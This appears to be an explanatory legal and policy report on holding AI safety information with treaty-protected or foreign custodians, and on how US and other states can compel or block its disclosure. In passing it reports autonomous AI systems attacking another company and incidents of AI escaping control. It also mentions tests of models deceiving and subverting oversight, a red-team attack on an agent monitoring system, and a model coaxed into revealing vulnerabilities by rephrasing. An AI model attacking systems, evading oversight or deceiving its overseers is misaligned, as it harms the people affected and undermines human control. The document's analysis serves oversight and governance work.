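# Holding AI safety information in international or treaty-protected bodies

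## What AI safety information is and why someone might hold it abroad

AI safety information means non-public facts about an AI system's dangers: incident reports, evaluation results, security weaknesses and staff disclosures. Most of it originates in a few companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI in the United States, and much of it never leaves them. Some now goes to outside evaluators, private organisations that test AI models and report on the risks. A custodian is a body that holds such information for others under agreed rules of access. A depositor is the company, person or state that places information with a custodian.

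An AI developer's home state, meaning the state whose law governs the developer, can order people to produce documents or testify, even if they have promised confidentiality, and can punish those who refuse. Some international institutions in other fields are protected from such compulsion. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) holds confidential declarations about states' nuclear material, and the International Committee of the Red Cross relies on a privilege against giving evidence about what its staff see in war. Whether a custodian of AI safety information could or should have similar protection depends first on what the information is and who has it now.

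### Four kinds of information and who holds them

A serious incident report describes harm or near-harm that an AI system caused, including what the system did, which controls failed and what the developer changed afterwards. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that autonomous systems belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026, and that the attack shook the field. In such a case, the developer and the victim hold different logs. METR, a US nonprofit that tests the most advanced models, also collects incident reports through a web form. The answers are stored on the servers of the form's provider, Google or Airtable, according to METR's *Privacy Notice*.

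A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could do serious harm, either at someone's request or on its own. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announced that the company's Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The result is public, but the transcripts and the methods used to draw out the capability are sensitive. Outside testers may also have some of this material, since OpenAI arranged external assessments of its earlier GPT-5 model that covered offensive hacking, the planning of laboratory work, deception and the subversion of oversight.

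Descriptions of security weaknesses are shared less widely. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported on an exercise in which an outside researcher attacked the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Anthropic received the 26-page write-up, and only some METR staff saw even a redacted version. METR published more detailed findings in May. A document like this is most dangerous before the developer fixes the weaknesses, so a custodian might need to guard it closely for months and hardly at all after that.

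The fourth kind is an employee's disclosure of a danger, with or without the employer's approval. The source's identity is itself sensitive and may be held only in the listener's memory. OpenAI's current arrangements with outside assessors make it hard for employees to disclose a danger to them without the company knowing. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts the assessors from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, they must bring OpenAI in before discussing anything substantive, NPR reports.

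### What the evaluators may see and publish

Evaluators gained much deeper access in the autumn of 2026, and the terms show how much control a private custodian has over its own files. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, outsiders would see the material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. The six-member team has company equipment and workspace, and may use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings.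 It can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls within them.

That improved on earlier terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, although it made no redactions. They worked only from the company's internal risk report.

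The power to redact mattered much more in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studies how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, a wider power than the predefined categories suggest. The company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still give its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

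METR had also seen a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Through this access, the public still learned of a disagreement it would not otherwise have known about, though readers could not check much of the basis for it.

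OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to subvert the controls placed on them.

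*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of its publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

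Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks with a handful of models and can read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may well be the ones that matter most. Disputes go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the complete findings. Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI had already asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

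Critics told NPR that this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised that month. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that such work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

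These terms settle what an evaluator may tell the public, but not what happens when a government asks for the information. Transluce's published conditions cover access, pay, staffing, disputes and publication, but none deals with a court order.

### The case for a custodian beyond one state's reach

One argument for holding this information abroad is that a government that alone sees every developer's weaknesses can use them. It could exploit an unrepaired flaw for its own intelligence work, or threaten one company with exposure while sparing a more helpful rival. Even if it does neither, a developer that knows the government has this information will act with that threat in mind. One small nonprofit has already had a view across four competitors. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable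 internal models. Whoever can compel METR can try to obtain the same view.

The other argument is that developers and their staff report less when they expect the report to be used against them in a prosecution, licensing decision or lawsuit. An engineer with doubts about a model has little reason to report them to a body whose files a regulator can open. A developer outside the United States has even less reason to disclose its weaknesses to an organisation that answers to American courts. A custodian that could credibly refuse every state access to its files might learn of near-misses that nobody would otherwise report.

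This is plausible, but the events of 2026 support it only in part. Anthropic says it withholds information because of malicious actors, commercial sensitivity and the risk of helping other developers move faster. Those are reasons to keep secrets from the public and from competitors, and a domestic custodian could address them. A domestic law that barred prosecutors from using safety reports could also work, at least where people trusted the government to obey it, so the case for holding information abroad has to rest on distrust of the state itself.

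A foreign custodian also does little to protect information that the developer keeps at home, because the home state can get it from the developer. This applies to most evaluation results and incident logs. A foreign custodian is most useful for information the developer does not have, such as an employee's disclosure, an evaluator's own analysis, or a comparison across several companies that none of them could make alone.

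### The case against

Governments have legitimate reasons to know about dangers. If a model can break into many well-protected systems without human guidance, the authorities responsible for hospitals, power grids and banks need to know early and in enough detail to act. A custodian that withheld such a result to stay neutral would be protecting the wrong party. The custodian could instead tell a government that a danger exists but withhold the names and technical details. This would help with some incidents, but not much when defenders need those details.

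A national government is also more accountable than a foreign body. Voters can remove a government that misuses or ignores safety information, and a legislature can question officials in public. A foreign body answers to its member states or its own board, which is a much weaker connection to the people at risk. Elected authorities are already asking questions. In September 2026 the science committee of the US House of Representatives met representatives of Anthropic, METR, Hugging Face and OpenAI for a briefing on incidents in which AI escaped control, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic is preparing a proposal, due on 15 December, on how governments could support embedded evaluators. Such support would bring the state closer to the evaluators than it would be if a foreign body held the information.

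Protection from compelled disclosure would also protect depositors who do not deserve it. A company facing a lawsuit over an incident might deposit its most damaging analysis abroad and keep no copy. Any serious design would need a rule against this, and the custodian would have to enforce it against the depositors whose cooperation it needs.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a problem with holding safety information confidentially, whether at home or abroad. She thinks outside evaluators have a valuable part to play in auditing companies, but worries that people are discussing auditing before the science is ready. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and she thinks nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. If she is right, keeping evidence confidential has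 a drawback even when it is stored securely, because other researchers cannot test it. This seems a strong objection to making confidentiality the default, but it has less force for an unrepaired security flaw or an informant's name, where publication would do direct harm.

### Location, immunity and privilege

People who propose to put sensitive records "in Switzerland" or "under a treaty" often run together three different protections.

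The physical location of records determines which country's police can seize the server, but not who can be ordered to retrieve the contents. METR is a Delaware corporation that keeps its email and documents with Google and its staff messages with Slack, both American companies, according to METR's *Privacy Notice*. If METR moved every file to a server in Geneva, it would still be a Delaware corporation, and an American court could still order it to retrieve them.

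An information holder's legal status depends on what kind of body it is. A treaty can give an organisation immunity from legal process, so that courts and agencies may not proceed against it or its staff. It can also make the organisation's archives inviolable, so that nobody may search them, seize them or order their production. The host state, where the body has its offices or servers, usually grants it protections on its territory through a headquarters agreement, which does not bind states that have not joined it. A data embassy also relies on an agreement, in which one country agrees to treat a set of servers on its territory as another country's protected premises. Locating the servers abroad adds little protection beyond that agreement.

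Testimonial privilege is a person's right to refuse to give evidence, even to a court that otherwise has authority over them. An analyst might hear an employee's disclosure while working at a custodian, return home to the United States, and then be subpoenaed to say who spoke to her. Keeping the records on a server in Geneva would not protect her from having to testify. Immunity might, if it extends to former staff and the United States has accepted it. A privilege would let her refuse to name the employee. For a written description of a security flaw, the inviolability of the archive matters most.

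Private evaluators rely on other safeguards. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, refers to unreleased models by animal codenames, and lets only the researchers on an evaluation see a model's output. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR access key for public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that they obtained nothing sensitive. Codenames and access controls help protect against leaks and theft, but they give METR no grounds for refusing a court's demand for information.

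As of early December 2026, no known custodian of AI safety information has treaty protection. International AI agencies with that protection have only been proposed, and the outside evaluators that now see developers' secrets do so under contract.

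## How a state can demand or block information held in another country

Contracts between developers and evaluators do not bind the US government, which began ordering developers to hand over AI safety information in October 2026. On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. These are formal orders, similar to subpoenas, for evidence an agency wants before it decides whether to sue. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing material and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

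On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and its spokesperson said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). No later step had become public by early December. OpenAI has promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*), so a court may never have to rule on the demands.

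Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, report that the FTC's investigation covers METR, an outside evaluator, as well as the two developers. Constantin (2026), in *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*, reports that the agency planned to request information from METR. It is not publicly known whether METR has received a demand.

Suppose one of these developers had written a report on a serious incident in August and deposited a copy with a private foundation in Geneva that has no treaty protection. What could the FTC do to get the report?

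### The developer's duty to produce it

The FTC would first demand the report from the developer. The FTC Act lets the agency demand documents in the recipient's "possession, custody, or control", a phrase that the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure also use for ordinary lawsuits. If the report is still on the developer's systems, the developer possesses it and has to produce it, even though there is also a copy in Geneva.

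A developer that had kept no copy would have a better argument, and the outcome would depend on how the court interpreted "control". Most federal appeals courts ask whether a company has the legal right to obtain a document on demand. Some, including the one that covers New York, also count the practical ability to get it. Anthropic and OpenAI are in San Francisco, where the narrower test applies. In *In re Citric Acid Litigation* (1999), the appeals court for the western states refused to enforce a subpoena to the American accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand for papers that its Swiss affiliate held, because the American firm had no legal power to make the Swiss firm hand them over.

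The developer therefore controls the copy in Geneva if the terms of the deposit let it withdraw the report whenever it likes. Giving up any right to get the report back would probably end that control, but the developer would also lose the use of its own incident report. Few developers would accept that for a document their engineers need.

Even then, the FTC could demand written answers about the incident and question the people who wrote the report. A court might also order the developer to consent to its release. In *Doe v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a judge could make the target of an investigation sign a form authorising banks in Bermuda and the Cayman Islands to disclose his records. A custodian that releases deposits whenever the depositor consents would be vulnerable to the same tactic. It would need a rule that compelled consent does not count, and it would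 have to apply that rule even when the depositor pleads that it faces heavy fines.

Sending the only copy of a record abroad to frustrate an investigation could be a crime. Under federal law, concealing a record with intent to obstruct a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction carries up to 20 years in prison, even if the agency has not yet opened an investigation. A developer that routinely deposits reports and keeps the originals faces little risk under this law, but the risk is much greater for one that sends its worst report to Geneva after an incident and deletes the original.

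If the developer refuses an FTC demand, there is no automatic fine, and the agency has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The developer can argue that the demand is too broad or outside the agency's powers, but under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), courts generally enforce a demand that is within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant to the investigation. Defying the court's order is contempt, which can bring fines that accumulate daily.

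The FTC must refuse public records requests for the material it obtains, but it may share that material with Congress and with other law-enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential. This partly addresses a developer's worry about publicity, but not a worry about the government itself.

### Servers in another country

For a time, American law gave some protection to data on foreign servers. In December 2013, a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant in a drug investigation for the contents of an email account. Microsoft had stored the messages in Dublin because it kept users' data near the country they named when they signed up. It handed over the account records it held in the United States but refused to hand over the messages, even though its American staff could retrieve them without going to Ireland.

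An appeals court ruled for Microsoft in 2016. Prosecutors had obtained the warrant under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, and the court found no sign that Congress had meant the Act's warrants to apply abroad. The court thought the invasion of privacy would take place in Dublin, where Microsoft would access the messages. The government appealed to the Supreme Court, which heard the case in February 2018. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March, prosecutors obtained a new warrant under it, and the Court declared the case moot in April.

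The CLOUD Act requires providers of communications and cloud-computing services to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether they store it inside or outside the United States. American authorities can therefore demand a Geneva foundation's files from Google, Microsoft or Amazon, even if the foundation chooses a Swiss data centre. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval. He added that no such transfer had happened.

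The Act is narrower than its critics sometimes suggest. It settles which data a valid order covers, but investigators still need the order. To get the contents of someone's files, they normally need a warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that the files contain evidence of a crime. The FTC cannot obtain a warrant because its investigation is civil. It would also have little reason to go to the cloud provider while the developer has the original. In 2017 the Justice Department advised even criminal prosecutors to seek a company's data from the company itself where they can.

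Encryption protects against this route more reliably than the choice of data centre does. If the foundation encrypts every deposit before uploading it and keeps the keys in its own office, the provider can hand over the deposits only in unreadable form. The CLOUD Act does not itself require providers to be able to decrypt data. The provider would still have records of when the foundation's staff logged in and how much they uploaded, which might help identify a depositor.

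### When foreign law forbids disclosure

A custodian might rely on its host state's law to stop an American order, or at least to make the American agency ask the host government first. The Supreme Court considered both arguments in *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. US District Court* (1987). Two people hurt in a plane crash in Iowa had sued the French state-owned companies that built and sold the aircraft. The companies argued that the plaintiffs had to request documents held in France through the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty under which courts in one country ask authorities in another to collect evidence. They also cited a French law that made it a crime to disclose the documents any other way.

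The Court held that the treaty was optional. By five votes to four, it also refused to make litigants try the treaty first. A judge should instead weigh the circumstances, including

- how important the documents are to the case,
- how specific the request is,
- whether the information originated in the United States,
- whether there is another way to get it, and
- how far ordering or refusing disclosure would damage the interests of each country.

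The French law did not deprive an American court of the power to order disclosure.

Most of these considerations would count against a developer trying to protect a deposited incident report. The report originated in the United States, it concerns an American company, and the government has a strong interest in how AI systems attacked other people's computers. An analysis the custodian wrote in Geneva using information from several countries would be easier to defend. Because availability is also a consideration, a judge is more likely to order the custodian to disclose information if it is the only source than if the FTC can get the facts from the developer.

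Blocking laws forbid people to give evidence to foreign authorities or restrict how they may do so. Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code punishes anyone who performs a public authority's function for a foreign state on Swiss territory without permission. Collecting evidence can count as such a function because Swiss law leaves it to judges and officials. The ordinary maximum sentence is three years in prison. In 2021 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the head of an asset-management firm who had given client records to the US Justice Department. An employee of the Geneva foundation who answered an FTC demand by emailing a deposited report to Washington could face the same charge.

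American judges often discount such laws if the foreign government rarely enforces them. Only one conviction under the French law is known, in a case that ended in 2007 with a €10,000 fine. But even a real risk of prosecution may not excuse a company from disclosing information. In *Richmark Corp. v. Timber Falling Consultants* (1992), a Chinese company refused to reveal its assets to a creditor, saying Chinese secrecy law forbade it. The appeals court accepted that disclosure might expose the company to prosecution in China, but upheld a contempt penalty of $10,000 a day.

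A blocking law can therefore expose the custodian to conflicting demands from two legal systems, and may not protect it from either. How much it helps depends on where the custodian's people and money are. If everyone who can open the archive lives in Switzerland and the foundation has no American assets, an American court has little to seize, and staff have a strong reason to obey Swiss law. A fundraising office in San Francisco would give the court much more leverage. Article 271 also does not stop the developer from handing over its original in California.

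A state can also ask the host state for help instead of compelling disclosure itself. In criminal cases, the United States and Switzerland do this under a mutual legal assistance treaty signed in 1973. The Justice Department sends a request to the Swiss Federal Office of Justice, which checks it and passes it to Swiss authorities to carry out. Those authorities can generally use searches and other coercive measures only if the conduct would also be a crime in Switzerland, and the Swiss government can refuse a request that would harm the country's sovereignty or security. People affected by the request may be able to challenge the handover in a Swiss court.

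A review group that President Obama appointed reported in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer other countries' requests for information. That delay might give a developer time to fix a flaw in an AI system before the details are handed over, but it would do little to protect the name of an employee who reported a danger.

The FTC could not send a request under the 1973 treaty, which covers criminal matters, because its current investigation is civil. The Hague Evidence Convention covers civil matters, but a court has to make the request, and the evidence has to be for judicial proceedings that are under way or contemplated. These limits protect a Swiss custodian, provided American courts cannot order it directly to hand over the information.

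A state can sometimes compel an organization to produce records held in another country. In 2019 a US federal appeals court upheld penalties of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that would not produce records in an investigation of money laundering for North Korea. The banks argued that investigators should have used the legal assistance treaty with China. The court disagreed, partly because China had seldom provided useful records in response to such requests. Two of the banks had accepted American jurisdiction when they opened branches in the United States. The third had no branch there, but it had an account with an American bank, and an anti-terrorism law allowed the government to subpoena records connected with such accounts. That law applies only to banks, so an account in New York would not expose a Geneva foundation to demands for records in the same way, but an office in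 the United States might.

### Following one report through every copy

By the time the FTC asks for the August report, copies exist in several places and several people know its contents. Each copy and each person is exposed to the request in a different way.

| Copy | How a US agency could get it | What might prevent this |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's original | A demand to the developer | Nothing that the deposit adds |
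| The custodian's copy | An order to the custodian, if US courts have authority over it, or a request to the host state | No American presence, a blocking law, or a treaty making the archive inviolable |
| The cloud provider's copy | A warrant to a provider subject to US law | Encryption with keys the provider does not have |
| What the custodian's staff know | A subpoena to a staff member, especially one in the United States | Immunity or a testimonial privilege, if the United States recognises it |
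| What authorised readers know or have copied | An order to any reader within reach | Strict limits on who reads the report and what they take away |

The location of a custodian's backups matters as much as the location of its main data centre. The payments network SWIFT is based in Belgium but kept a mirror of its records in the United States, and the US Treasury subpoenaed them there after the attacks of September 2001.

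People are harder to keep out of a court's reach than files. A federal court can subpoena staff who return to the United States. It can also order an American citizen or resident living abroad to come back and testify, if the evidence is necessary and the court cannot get it another way. In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court upheld fines against an American oil executive in France who had ignored two such orders. A custodian of American safety information would want to hire Americans, because many of the people who understand AI systems live and work in the United States, but each American it hires is another person American courts can order to testify.

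Letting outsiders read the information creates a different problem. Suppose the custodian lets a British regulator read the August report because the same model is on sale in Britain. Any notes the regulator takes become government records in a country that cooperates closely with the United States. The custodian could reduce this risk by having people read the report on a screen at its office and take nothing away, although they would still remember the main points.

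The US government is also creating ways to get information from the developer's original records without an investigation. Curi reports that in October 2026 a White House task force on advanced AI, co-chaired by the FTC's chair, announced an industry-wide mandate for companies to notify it of incidents immediately and fix them. A developer would still have that duty if it had deposited the information confidentially in Geneva.

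A foreign custodian cannot fully protect even information that the developer never had. If an employee tells the custodian that her company has hidden a dangerous test result, the developer has no record of what she said, so a demand for its documents will not reveal it. But if she used a company laptop, the network logs may show that she contacted the custodian. If the FTC asks her under oath whom she told, she has to answer unless some privilege applies. The custodian can protect its own record of what she said and make it less likely that anyone will know to question her.

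A custodian's comparison of several companies is better protected than the raw material behind it. The FTC can begin its own comparison by sending Anthropic and OpenAI lengthy demands on the same subjects. But it would lack the custodian's judgements, such as which of two similar failures is more serious, and any information from developers outside American jurisdiction.

The custodian's own findings lose much of their protection once it shares them with a developer. If its analysts discover a weakness in a model, they have to tell the developer so that its engineers can repair it, and the FTC can then demand the developer's copy of the warning. The custodian could deliver warnings orally, but engineers need technical details and would probably write them down. It could instead send the developer only what the repair requires and keep the wider analysis to itself. This seems the most workable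 arrangement, though it gives the developer less evidence that the warning is sound.

### How the home state can forbid the deposit

The developer's home state may not allow it to send its report to Geneva. US export controls apply to technical information as well as goods. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, define "technology" as information necessary for activities such as developing, producing or using an item. Whether sending it abroad requires a licence depends on the item, the destination and the recipient. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

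A general account of how an AI system misbehaved would probably not need a licence, but step-by-step instructions for making a model write attack software might. The rules on technology for "intrusion software" (software built to defeat a computer's defences) exempt the disclosure of vulnerabilities to people responsible for fixing them or coordinating the fix. A custodian that organises repairs has a much better claim to this exemption than one that only stores reports.

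The regulations also do not count sending unclassified technology abroad as an export if it stays encrypted from end to end to an approved standard and the sender does not deliberately store it in certain countries, including China and Russia. The developer could therefore keep an encrypted backup in Geneva. This exception would not cover giving the key to the foundation's foreign staff, who could not check the report or warn anyone about it without the key. Published information is mostly free of these controls, so a developer might need a licence to share a finding in confidence with five people in Geneva but not to post it on its website.

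In June 2026 the US government showed that it could impose restrictions quickly. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on 12 June, after the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access by all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States". The order also covered Anthropic employees who were not US citizens, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic cut off every customer to make sure it complied. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of US export-control powers of this kind.

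The dispute began over AI safety information. Media reports said researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got Fable 5 to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, then took the finding to the White House. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, gives this account and adds that, by some reports, Amazon told Anthropic first. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said rival models could find them too. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability normal for any model built to write secure code.

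The order restricted access to models, and nothing public suggests that it covered reports about them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government has not published the order, which makes its legal basis hard to assess. But a similar order covering technical details of the flaw would have severely hampered an international custodian. Most of its staff would be foreign nationals, so the developer could not have shown them the details even at a meeting in San Francisco.

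Classification is a stricter barrier but applies to less information. Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, US officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. This usually excludes a developer's own incident report, but may well include the results of a test run by a government laboratory or by a contractor for the government. A developer that knowingly passed classified results to Geneva would risk prosecution.

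Information about nuclear weapon design is an exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts it whoever produced it, even if no official has classified it. In 1979 the US government used the Act to obtain a temporary ban on a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, although the author had relied on unclassified sources. It dropped the case after others published similar material. If a model under test produced accurate details of a weapon design, the transcript could fall under this law, even if only the developer's engineers had seen it. Such a transcript would be among the records least likely to leave the country lawfully, although it is also among the most important that a custodian might want.

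Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. If the consequences are serious, a company that breaks the rule can be fined up to 5 million yuan and lose its business licence. Article 36 therefore works as a blocking law if the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demands data that a developer in Hangzhou stores in China.

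Its wording does not forbid a deposit with a private foundation or an international organisation, since neither is a court or a police force. Chinese officials might still object if they expected a foreign court to obtain the data from the custodian. They also have other powers that apply more directly to a deposit. Companies must pass a government security assessment before they send "important data" abroad, and officials have considerable discretion over what counts as important. State-secrets law, which China revised in 2024, covers science and technology and can apply to information that the government did not produce.

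China also keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020 the government added several AI technologies to the restricted list, including systems that recommend content to individual users. A company needs approval before it starts substantive negotiations with a foreign recipient over a restricted technology. If the catalogue restricted the technical material in a deposit, a Chinese developer would need state approval before negotiating terms with the body in Geneva.

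A custodian that wanted deposits from both American and Chinese developers would therefore need both governments to at least tolerate it. It could seek permission in advance, for instance through a general licence from the Commerce Department and a standing approval from Beijing that covered defined kinds of incident report. Each government would probably want to decide what the definitions excluded, and either could withdraw its permission after an embarrassing incident, when the custodian would most need the information.

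## Legal immunity for international organisations and their archives

A private foundation in Geneva can ignore an American order only while it stays beyond the reach of American courts. An international organisation may be better protected. If the United States had accepted the organisation's immunity, it could lawfully refuse an FTC demand for the August incident report, even if it kept the report at an office in Washington.

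### How a body acquires immunity

Most international organisations get their immunity from a treaty. The founding treaty or a separate agreement obliges the states that join it to keep their courts and police away from the organisation's property, records and staff. Other states have no such obligation. In some countries, including Britain and Canada, courts will not apply a treaty until domestic law puts it into effect. Canadian Lawyer's *SCC strikes down subpoena of World Bank employees* explains that the World Bank's immunity in Canada rests on an Act of Parliament and two cabinet orders.

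A headquarters agreement adds protection only in the host state. Governments that invite a new intergovernmental organisation often model these agreements on the UN's immunity conventions, according to UIA's *Convention on Privileges and Immunities of Specialized Agencies* (1988).

A state can also grant immunity under its own law, usually by naming the body in an official order. The United States does this for dozens of organisations.

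A private foundation does not gain these immunities by moving to Geneva. It becomes an ordinary Swiss legal person, and Swiss prosecutors can search its offices as they could any local charity's. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria began in 2002 as a foundation under Swiss law and became immune in Switzerland only after the Swiss government signed an agreement with it in 2004. For immunity in the United States, it needed an Act of Congress that classed it as a public international organisation, followed by a presidential order in January 2006. The International Committee of the Red Cross, another private Swiss body, has status agreements with many states. Switzerland's Host State Act now sets out which kinds of body the Swiss government may protect.

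### The UN Convention of 1946

The Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (United Nations, 1946) was the model for many later agreements. Section 2 gives the UN and its property "immunity from every form of legal process", wherever the property is and whoever holds it, unless the UN expressly waives immunity in a particular case. Section 4 makes the UN's archives and "all documents belonging to it or held by it" inviolable wherever they are.

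The words "held by it" would matter to a custodian of AI safety information because the custodian would hold deposited incident reports that still belong to the developer. If a treaty protected only the custodian's "archives", a lawyer could argue that other people's documents were not covered. Copies on a cloud provider's servers raise a similar doubt, because the provider holds them and the developer may own them. A new treaty could settle both points by expressly covering deposits and copies that contractors store for the custodian.

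The Convention also makes UN officials immune from legal process for what they say, write and do in their official capacity. Outside experts on UN missions have the same immunity for their mission work, even after the mission ends, and their papers are inviolable. An AI researcher who spent three months analysing deposits for a custodian could have the same protections as these experts if the custodian's treaty copied this provision.

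The protection can apply even against the expert's own country. In 1989 the International Court of Justice considered the case of Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian whom the UN had asked to write a report on human rights and young people. Romania had prevented him from travelling to Geneva to present it. The court advised that the Convention covered him, and that experts could rely on it against their own state unless that state had made a reservation.

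Government delegates have less protection. Under section 15, their immunities do not apply against the state they represent or their state of nationality. If the custodian's governing board consisted of national delegates who could read deposits, an American court could question the American delegate about the August report. It would be safer to let the board set policy and budgets without seeing the files.

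The Convention takes effect in each country when that country joins. The United States, which hosts the UN's headquarters, did not join until 1970. Until then, the UN's protection there came mainly from its headquarters agreement and a 1945 US statute.

### The US International Organizations Immunities Act

The International Organizations Immunities Act is codified in Title 22 of the U.S. Code. To qualify for immunity under the Act, a body must be a public international organisation in which the United States takes part under a treaty or an Act of Congress, and the president must designate it by executive order. A custodian of AI safety information that other countries set up without the United States would not qualify unless Congress made an exception, as it did for the Global Fund.

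A designated organisation has the same immunity from suit and judicial process as foreign governments. Nobody may confiscate its property, or search it without the organisation's express waiver, and its archives are inviolable. The Act does not define "archives" or mention documents that an organisation holds for others, so the scope of its protection is less clear than under the UN Convention.

The president can withhold any of these protections, attach conditions to them, or revoke an organisation's designation. The Act allows revocation "at any time", for abuse of the privileges or "for any other reason", and does not require notice, a hearing or the consent of Congress.

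Presidents have used their power to withhold protections. When Ronald Reagan designated Interpol, the international police organisation, under the Act in 1983, his order left out the protections for its property and archives. The Act did not make Interpol's files in the United States inviolable until Barack Obama removed the exception in 2009. The outright revocations listed in the U.S. Code concern bodies that had closed or been replaced, such as the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, and none appears to have been an attempt to gain access to files.

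Still, a custodian that relied on the Act alone would depend for its protection on the president, who also appoints the FTC's commissioners. A president who wanted a deposited report could remove the immunity and then demand the report. A treaty that the United States had ratified would protect the custodian better, especially if withdrawal required long notice. That protection would not be absolute either, because American courts apply a later Act of Congress over an earlier treaty when the two clearly conflict.

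### Suing an organisation: *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*

The US Supreme Court narrowed the Act's protection against lawsuits in 2019. Residents of Gujarat, in western India, had sued the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for lending to private companies. The IFC had lent $450 million for the coal-fired Tata Mundra power plant, on condition that the plant met environmental standards. The residents claimed that the plant had damaged their environment, health and livelihoods, and that IFC staff in Washington had negligently failed to enforce the conditions. Lower courts dismissed the case because they read the 1945 Act as giving organisations virtually absolute immunity.

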